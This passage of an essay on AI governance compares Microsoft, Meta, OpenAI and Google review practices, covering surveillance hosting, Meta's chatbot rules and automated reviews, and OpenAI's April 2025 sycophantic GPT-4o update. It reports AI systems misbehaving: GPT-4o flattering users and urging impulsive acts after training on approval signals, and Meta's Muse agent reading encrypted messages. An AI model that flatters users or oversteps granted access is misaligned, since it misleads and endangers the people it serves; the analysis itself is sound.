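The withdrawal may have done little to limit the surveillance. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the Guardian's report that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

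### What reviewers can know before a sale

Because the weakness is in Cowork itself, a reviewer can test how it responds to a malicious email before anyone buys the product. Cloud storage, however, works the same way whether a customer stores films or intercepted phone calls. Reviewers could foresee that some customer might use it for surveillance, but they could not tell which customer by examining the storage.

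Reviewers can learn more when Microsoft builds something for a particular customer. +972 Magazine reports that Microsoft engineers worked with Unit 8200 on a customised, separate area within Azure and were in daily contact with it. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had clearer indications of the purpose than the written record contained. If that is right, a reviewer who interviewed those executives before the contract might have discovered the plan. Microsoft has not mentioned a Sensitive Use review in its public statements about the case, and storage alone might not have triggered one, since the programme covers AI.

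In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the inquiry in June 2026, Microsoft promises stronger review before national-security contracts. It also promises to re-examine what should trigger further checks as a customer's work or political circumstances change. Further checks matter because a customer can describe its plans honestly and later change them, or lie about them from the start. Microsoft could, for example, ask a military customer for an explanation when its storage grows past a set limit. No one would have to read the customer's files, though the customer could still lie.

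The published findings give outsiders little to check. In May 2026 EFF, a digital rights group, complained that Microsoft had not specified which services it had suspended, and the closing summary still does not name them. It also does not mention Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that he left after the company investigated the office's work with the defence ministry.

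Employees may be the best source of information about what happens after a sale. GeekWire reports that in November 2025 Microsoft added a "Trusted Technology Review" section to its internal reporting portal, where employees can report, anonymously if they wish, that a product's development or use may violate company policy. Microsoft promises not to retaliate and has updated its whistleblower policy to address concerns about AI. It has not published how many reports it has received or whether any changed a contract.

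The portal may work least well for concerns about military customers, which is where Microsoft most needs it. Some employees hold security clearances from foreign governments, and the company has promised to review how it manages them. An engineer may know what a military customer is storing only because of such a clearance, and could be breaking the law by reporting it.

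## Meta: automated risk reviews and the chatbot rules staff approved

Microsoft uses software to sort its releases by risk, then has people review the sensitive ones. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, decided in 2025 to hand much more of the reviewing to software. Drawing on internal company documents, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, for the American broadcaster NPR, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

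Critics feared that by automating risk reviews, Meta would lose the human judgement that catches unexpected harm. Three months later, Reuters reported that Meta employees had approved rules allowing chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, which was a serious failure of human judgement.

### From a reviewer's approval to an instant decision

Under Meta's old system, reviewers checked whether a new feature might violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. People did almost all of this work, and a product team could not release an update to billions of users without the reviewers' approval. Meta introduced the new system in April and May 2025.

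| Step | Old procedure | New procedure in most cases |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the project | Experts gather information and complete standard forms | The product team fills in a questionnaire |
| Finding the risks | Reviewers discuss what could go wrong | Software gives an "instant decision" that lists risks and requirements |
| Clearing the launch | Reviewers approve it | The team confirms that it has met the requirements |
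| Review by a person | Normal | For some projects, such as those with new risks, or if the team asks |

Suppose a team wants to let teenagers share their location with friends of friends. The team tells the review software that the feature collects location data and that minors will use it. The software requires the team to turn sharing off by default and delete the data after 30 days. The team does both, confirms that it has, and launches the feature. A human reviewer might also have asked whether an abusive former boyfriend could befriend one of a girl's friends to track her location.

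The most important change is probably in who approves a launch, because Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. A team that is set back by a delay but bears little of the harm may launch when an outside reviewer would wait, as in the invented calculation about the job-ranking tool.

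According to eMarketer, the technology news site The Information reported in February 2025 that Meta's privacy teams might also lose authority over decisions to delay launches.

### The agreement with the Federal Trade Commission

In 2012 Meta reached an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator, over its handling of personal information. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that this agreement requires Meta to review products for privacy. In 2019 the company paid $5 billion for violating it. According to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, the 2019 settlement set strict expectations for privacy controls and required independent audits every other year until 2039.

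The audits give someone outside Meta a reason to examine the automated system. But the agreement concerns personal information, so it presumably does less to protect reviews of other risks. Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", its category for problems such as violent content and falsehoods.

According to an internal announcement, Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions and oversight for products and user data in the European Union, which has stricter rules for online platforms. This suggests that regulation can slow automation, though it doesn't mean that a person reviews every European release.

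### Meta's defence of automation

Meta told NPR it was automating only low-risk decisions and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audits automated decisions on projects no person has assessed.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, gave a fuller defence in June 2025 in an online conversation hosted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals (*Meta's risk evolution*, 2025). He objected to "unfortunate mischaracterizations" in the NPR report and said, "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." But he confirmed that teams would fill in a questionnaire and receive an instant decision. Meta had looked for decisions that its staff could write down in advance, such as rules for deleting data, so that software could apply them and nobody had to remember to. Any issue the software flagged, or any area it did not cover, would go to a person.

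Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a decision. In the location example, a person at Meta would have decided how long any product may keep location data, but nobody would have considered this feature. For many updates, the general rule is enough. Software is less likely than a tired reviewer to forget a deletion rule. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company wanting both speed and quality would need to use more AI and have people check it.

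The 90% figure is not alarming in itself either, since most changes to a large app are presumably minor. But the dangerous changes need to end up in the other 10%, which happens only if the software or the product team recognises that a project is unusual. A feature that looks ordinary on a questionnaire can cause a new kind of harm, and neither of them will send it to an expert.

*Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), written for the privacy group EPIC, cites Meta's record of releasing harmful technology as a reason to distrust the move to automated risk reviews. But much of that record dates from when people did the reviews, so it also counts against the old system.

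### What has emerged about the automated system

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff in a memo that a more consistent and automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" than manual reviews, so Meta needed fewer people in some areas. Radical Compliance thought the affected teams were the ones responsible for meeting the FTC settlement. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* puts the number of people who work primarily on privacy at more than 3,000, and 100 jobs would be about 3% of that.

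Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, gives the most detailed public account of the system. Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. In most cases AI does "a first pass", and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact problems. The software fills in forms, finds the applicable requirements, and looks for problems in proposals and code while a team is still building. Looking for problems this early could be an improvement, because ethics workers often complain that teams consult them too late to change anything.

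Protti also describes the reviews as faster and more accurate than before. He gives no error rate and does not say how many launches the reviews delayed. He also does not say what share of the automated decisions an expert checked, so "double checking" could mean reading every decision or only a few.

Muse, an AI agent that Meta released in September 2026, had the kind of problem a review needs to catch. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reports for Reuters on more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour by the agent. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she did not recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse's default setup on Android phones included permission to see push notifications. With help from Signal and the AI Now Institute,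 a research group, Reuters confirmed that Muse could use this permission to retrieve message text.

Other employees received bank balances that were not theirs. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were false information generated by the model. Reuters could not establish whether the balances belonged to real customers.

A questionnaire could easily miss the Signal problem. The team might have to state whether the product requests access to notifications and, if so, get the user's permission. Muse could meet that requirement even if the user didn't know that access to notifications would let an agent read encrypted messages. But nobody has reported how Meta reviewed Muse, and human reviewers might have missed the problem too.

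Figures from Meta's wider move to AI are also hard to connect to risk review. In August 2026 Reuters described Project OT, a plan to have AI take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) reports that Meta laid off 10% of its staff in May but stopped planning a second round. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, adds that major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%.

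The 40% rise in incidents is weaker evidence against automation than it seems, because the number of new or updated features reaching users also rose, by 36% in a year. If the two figures cover the same period, incidents per feature rose by only about 3% (1.40 ÷ 1.36 = 1.03). Users still faced 40% more incidents, but this could have happened even if the reviews were as good as before.

### The rules for chatbots

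In August 2025, Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It set out which chatbot behaviour employees and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's generative AI. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, the standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and describe a child as attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false stories about public figures if it added a disclaimer.

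According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. It is unclear how closely each of them read the 200 pages, but the approval looks weak whether they missed the examples about children or considered them and accepted them as the outer limit of what was allowed. The document warned that its standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" responses.

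Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples about children were wrong and contradicted company policies that prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. If so, the people training the chatbots used a detailed manual that contradicted Meta's own sound policy.

Several departments had approved the document with passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Meta removed those passages within weeks of Reuters asking about the document. Stone said the company had not revised other passages that Reuters had pointed out, and Meta declined to share the new version.

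### Staff who objected to the chatbots

Some employees had seen the danger much earlier, according to internal messages made public in January 2026 through a lawsuit against Meta by New Mexico's attorney general. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create romantic companions under 18 was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block this (Aaj News, *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*). Meta released the companion chatbots early that year.

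Employees also asked for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes one employee who wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls" but the leaders of the generative AI group refused, "stating Mark decision". The attorney general alleges that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected his safety staff's recommendations. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that he approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

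This evidence about Zuckerberg is second-hand. DZRH reports that the documents in the filing include no messages written by him, and that the messages from others also indicate he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors. Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" documents. But the messages show that heads of safety recognised a serious risk and wrote to each other about it while the product was new. They were free to criticise the product but apparently lacked the power to settle the matter.

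### What changed after the rules became public

Edward Markey, a US senator who had warned Meta about chatbots and minors in 2023, wrote to the company again after the Reuters report. He urged it to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether, according to his office. In January 2026, the week before the New Mexico documents became public, Meta announced that it had removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until a new version was ready. This changed the product much more than deleting a few examples from a manual. By then Meta faced press coverage, political pressure and an approaching trial, so it is impossible to say which mattered most.

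The New Mexico case was mainly about Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about adults sexually exploiting children on the platforms. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to pay another $567 million. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that this money will go to treatment and prevention programmes. The judge also ordered restrictions on AI chatbots, a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, and warnings on the platforms.

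The judge compared the platforms' psychological harm to children with pollution from factories. His order makes Meta pay for some of that harm, but it may not change the chatbots soon. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that the safeguards apply only to children in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline for introducing them, and that it plans to appeal. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million over harm to children’s wellbeing* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the changes would last five years once in force.

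Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a case about addictive social media features and the collection of children's data, so the settlement is not a penalty for the chatbot rules. The agreed changes include daily time limits and no push notifications during school hours. The settlement equals about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, and the two New Mexico penalties together equal less than two days of it.

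### A risk nobody sees and a rule everybody approves

The main danger of automated review is that information never reaches anyone who could act on it. For example, a team might describe its feature in ordinary terms, so the software would find only ordinary risks and no expert would hear about the feature. Having experts examine a sample of ordinary-looking projects could reduce this danger.

They would do less to prevent a repeat of the chatbot case, where the approvers could see the harmful rule in plain English. Meta needed someone who would refuse to approve it and whose refusal would have affected the decision. It is unclear whether the child safety staff who objected to the companions had any say over the standards.

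Automation could also make a bad rule more harmful. Sherman's defence is that people write the rules and software applies them. If software had checked a flirtatious chatbot against the 2025 standards, it would have passed the chatbot every time. A person reading the chatbot's conversation with an eight-year-old might have been horrified and ignored the standards.

But software could have helped find the contradiction that Stone described. Protti writes that Meta's system can compare new products with a large library of policies and regulations. Comparing the standards with the company's ban on sexualised roleplay would have been a good use for it, provided someone had to act on the result.

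### How Meta could test its automated reviews

Meta has published the right kind of figures for content moderation, the separate job of deciding which posts break its rules. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes the company's claim that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English. Both accounts could be true, since the systems could do well on average but badly for some groups.

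For risk review, Meta could take a random sample of projects that the software had cleared and have two separate groups of human experts examine each one without seeing the software's answers. It should use two groups because people also disagree, as the two NeurIPS committees did. If the software missed about as many serious risks as one group missed when compared with the other, automation would probably not have made detection worse.

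The sample would need to be large. Suppose Meta carries out 30,000 reviews a year, automates 27,000 of them, and the software misses a serious risk in one of every 500, or 54 a year. An audit of 500 randomly chosen projects would still have a 37% chance of finding none of them, even if the auditors never made a mistake. Meta would have to audit about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. So a company that audits a few hundred decisions and finds no problem has learned little about rare, serious failures.

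Meta could also run old proposals through the software, including some for products that later caused harm, using only the rules that existed before the harm was discovered. Finally, it could count how often each kind of review delayed or changed a launch, and how many serious incidents there were per launch. It would have to compare projects of similar risk, because the human reviewers now get the hardest cases and may have more incidents for that reason alone.

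These tests would not expose a harmful rule that the software and the experts both accept. Someone outside the company would have to read the rules to catch it, but Meta has declined to share the revised chatbot standards, even with the reporters who found the problem.

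## OpenAI: user metrics against expert judgement in the GPT-4o update

Meta's chatbot manual permitted conduct that the company later called wrong. OpenAI's written principles, by contrast, ruled out sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or their interests. Yet in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so flattering that it had to withdraw it within days. Some of its testers had sensed a problem, but the company went ahead because users in a trial liked the new version.

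OpenAI explained the decision in unusual detail, and employees gave reporters further details, so outsiders know far more about this release than about almost any at Microsoft or Meta.

### A written rule against flattery

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, its account of how they should behave. It published the first version in May 2024. In a 63-page expansion in February 2025, it asked for less sycophancy, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported. On 11 April, OpenAI (2025) published the version that was in force during the GPT-4o update, which has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under that section, the model should give the same facts however the user phrases a factual question. When people ask for criticism of their work, it should behave like "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

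The examples set a strict standard. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. A reply that praises its vivid image but never mentions the syllables counts as a violation. Assuring a man who cheated on his girlfriend that she will forgive him is also a violation, because the Spec prohibits even white lies.

This is much more specific than "be fair", and a tester could turn the haiku into a test question in a few minutes. But the section sets no limit on how often a model may break the rule before OpenAI must hold back a release. OpenAI also acknowledged in the document that its released models did not yet fully follow it.

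### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rest come from Fortune and from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025).

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
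| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, announces that it has improved ChatGPT's "intelligence and personality" |
| Saturday 26 April | Staff monitor early use while users complain about flattery |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw the update, and late that night changes the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery |
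| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Altman announces that all free users have the earlier version back |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its full explanation |

When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the update reached many people even in a few days.

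### How a reward for popular answers can produce flattery

A language model first learns from a vast amount of text, then from examples of ideal answers. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which measure things the developer wants, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it. The developer decides how much weight each signal gets.

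Suppose a user asks about the cereal café, and the model writes one honest answer and one flattering one. The main signal, which measures accuracy and usefulness, gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.5. Users rate the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If user ratings have a quarter of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70, and the flattering one scores 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.60.

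| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 45% | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once user ratings have more than 37.5% of the weight. Suppose one team proposes to move 25% of the weight to thumbs-up ratings, and another proposes to move 20% to a second measure of popularity that gives the same scores. Each team tests its own change and finds that the honest answer still scores higher. When the company combines the changes, popularity has 45% of the weight and the flattering answer scores higher. Training then encourages flattery in general, including towards people who never rate an answer.

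OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, made changes to memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the staff who investigated concluded more simply that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

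Users also often rate a response before they can tell whether it is right. A user can press thumbs-up within seconds of reading that the café has potential, but won't find out for months whether it does. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation that traces the problem further back. ChatGPT showed users two answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI had already used those choices to train GPT-4o. Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. Some employees warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept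 using them in later updates because users liked the results so much.

### What each check could catch

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check before releasing it to everyone:

| Check | What it examined | Could it block a release? | Result in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness | OpenAI does not describe them as blocking | Generally good, but with no specific test for sycophancy |
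| Hands-on expert testing | How the model "felt" to experienced staff | No, its results were advice | Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes | No problem that stopped the release |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | No, but the results strongly influenced the decision | Favourable |

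Only the safety evaluations could formally block the release, and they tested mainly for harms other than sycophancy. A safety evaluation might test whether the model will help someone who wants to hurt others, while sycophancy usually harms a sincere user who wants good advice. OpenAI had some tests for behaviour such as deception and made-up facts, but used them mostly to track progress.

The offline evaluations could have included a sycophancy test. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made their work part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

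A more basic weakness of the A/B test was that it was much less independent of the training than it looked. It measured thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, the same sort of approval that OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model that has learned to earn approval will probably earn it again in a trial, whether or not its advice has improved.

An average can also hide serious harm to a small number of people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. In a trial of 100,000 people, that would be 70. If all 70 gave the new version a thumbs-down, they would lower its approval rate by at most 0.07 percentage points. Some might well have given it a thumbs-up because it agreed with them.

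OpenAI's expert testers do what it calls "vibe checks", which are meant to find problems that don't show up in the metrics. Several testers were uneasy about the update, though some were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI considered withholding the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the day OpenAI published its explanation, thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests (Willison, 2025).

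The choice must have looked lopsided, because it set measurements from real users against a feeling that several people could not quite explain. Ethics workers at other companies have had the same difficulty.

### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's permission, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The resulting account agrees with OpenAI's on the main events but adds three important things.

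Engineers made many candidate versions of the update and used intelligence and safety tests to narrow them down to a handful. A version they called HH performed best in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's explanation lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures, but doesn't mention that daily return helped HH stand out.

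The employees also described a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which ran the vibe check, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not use the word in their formal feedback. People who gave a warning also tend to remember it as clearer than it was. Even so, OpenAI's phrase "slightly off" probably understates what some of its staff knew.

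The rollback did not get rid of the problem. OpenAI told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced" behaviour. That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. According to its later technical report on GPT-5, OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version it kept, a change that has less effect than retraining.

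HH was available for less than a week, but other flattering versions lasted much longer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH can't account for most of these cases, and OpenAI and some experts say it remains unclear how much chatbots cause such crises in people who may already be ill. OpenAI was badly placed to find out, because its investigators were not searching conversations for signs of distress, only for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. This was still true in March, when Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them.

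Some employees had worried about this kind of harm years earlier. In 2020 OpenAI's technology powered Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, and some users became dependent on their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology responded to people in vulnerable states and found some of its answers disturbing. She told the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

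### Daily users as an incentive

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company and began closely tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said this was controversial among researchers, who asked why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025, when he was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

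A count of daily users does not show whether people return to ChatGPT because it is useful or because it flatters them. A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return, which "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is reasonable, but it leaves out the second possibility. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 users and studied 981 people for a month, and found that those who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not establish that heavy use harmed them, since they may have used it more because they were already lonely, but it does mean that a company that treats heavy use as success may be counting some of its unhappiest users.

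The financial pressure grew after the rollback. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Many users found it cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Turley told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

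In December Altman declared a "code red" after Google's new model overtook OpenAI's on LM Arena. The Journal reports that he told employees in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the method that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. One person who had worked on GPT-4o said it had given daily use a "'wow' bump". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took the memo to mean that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even if that meant more sycophancy. The memo, as reported, does not support so strong a claim. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects. OpenAI said it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review.

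Still, the incentive was stronger than it had been in April. In *OpenAI missed an internal goal of reaching 1B weekly active ChatGPT users*, Jin reported in 2026 that the company had missed that goal for the end of 2025 and then several monthly revenue targets. Anyone who wanted to delay a popular model because it seemed a bit too friendly would have had to justify the delay despite these missed targets.

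### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In its May 2025 explanation, OpenAI promised to change how it approves models. The most important promise was to let behaviour problems involving deception, reliability or personality block a release until someone resolved them. OpenAI said it would do this even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good, a rule that would have reversed its April decision to release the update.

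| Promise | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Block launches over behaviour problems | Some new blocking tests, but no known launch that OpenAI delayed because of sycophancy |
| Test for sycophancy before release | Kept for GPT-5 |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | OpenAI has not shown how testers' views affected later decisions |
| Sometimes add an "alpha" trial that interested users can join | Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5, which is not quite the same |
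| Explain the limitations of smaller updates too | OpenAI published safety results for an October 2025 update to GPT-5 |

The evidence is strongest for testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how models scored on conversations likely to provoke sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard version scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

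OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If it used a similar scoring method to test the result, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what the scorer penalized. However, users who complained that GPT-5 was cold had no reason to help OpenAI's case, so their complaints suggest that the model really had changed. A team that included Stanford psychiatrists also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. For the October update, OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and created new sets of test questions.

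It is harder to tell whether a bad result would stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking alignment evaluations" that a model must pass before staff can use it widely inside the company. OpenAI introduced them partly in response to the model's ability to attack well-protected computer systems, and paused internal work that did not comply with the new safeguards. So the company is willing to make a model's use depend on its behaviour, at least when the danger is a cyberattack. The card also reports tests of emotional reliance among users under 18, but this does not necessarily mean that a bad result on those tests could block a release.

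Before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, some employees asked for more time to improve the model and executives overruled them, according to the Journal. This suggests that executives could still choose to keep to the timetable when staff wanted to wait. It does not show that OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody has reported that these employees were worried about sycophancy.

No blocked launch is publicly known, but this proves little because OpenAI does not have to announce models it holds back. Like Microsoft, it could publish how many releases its checks delayed or changed. Georgetown Law (2025) goes further and recommends audits, independent evaluation and public disclosure to reduce the risks of sycophancy. Without such information, outsiders must rely mostly on anecdotes. In September 2026, for example, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that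 some users thought the flattery was as bad as ever, though the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise.

### When to trust users over testers

There is a good case for listening to users. ChatGPT serves hundreds of millions of people in different cultures, and a few employees with similar jobs can't know what all of them need. OpenAI admits that the testers' judgement is partly a matter of taste. The Model Behavior team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, so its taste couldn't be relied on to prevent a chatbot that was too friendly. A company that let such a team overrule users whenever the team disliked a model's tone could easily become paternalistic. One user told Altman that GPT-5 had "killed off" someone the user had come to appreciate as a friend. It would be arrogant to give that attachment no weight, though outsiders may find it worrying.

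Users also exposed the problem with the April update, within two days of its release. The A/B test had recorded which answers people liked but gave them little chance to explain what was wrong. After the release, people compared answers, tried absurd business ideas on the model and described the pattern in words. Part of OpenAI's mistake was relying on the least informative kind of user data. Its plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could help, as long as OpenAI doesn't measure satisfaction by whether people come back, because HH did well on that measure too.

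One correct warning doesn't show that testers should have a veto. OpenAI has not published how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If 10 of every 100 updates had a serious behaviour problem, and testers were uneasy about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 good ones, they would raise 35 warnings, of which only 8 (23%) would be right. Cancelling all 35 updates would waste 27 good ones. Testing each of the 35 for two more days would do little harm compared with releasing eight bad models to hundreds of millions of people.

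Those two days would probably have been enough in April. The Model Spec already said that a model should not change its position just to agree with the user. A tester could have given HH a hundred weak business plans twice, once as the user's idea and once as a stranger's, and counted how often it praised a plan only when it was presented as the user's. Running the same test on the previous version would have given the executives a number to compare with the A/B results.

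## Google: staff objections and the pledge on weapons

The OpenAI testers who felt uneasy about the April update gave their opinion and left the decision to executives, whereas thousands of Google employees tried to force a decision in 2018. They objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Within months Google had given up the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks, although more than 600 employees had asked it to refuse.

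### Project Maven

Maven's software flagged images in drone video for human analysts to review. A Google spokesperson described it as "for non-offensive uses only", according to Fortune (2018), and the company called the contract a test on unclassified images. The objectors were thinking about how it could be used later, since software that finds people in a video can also help someone choose whom to bomb.

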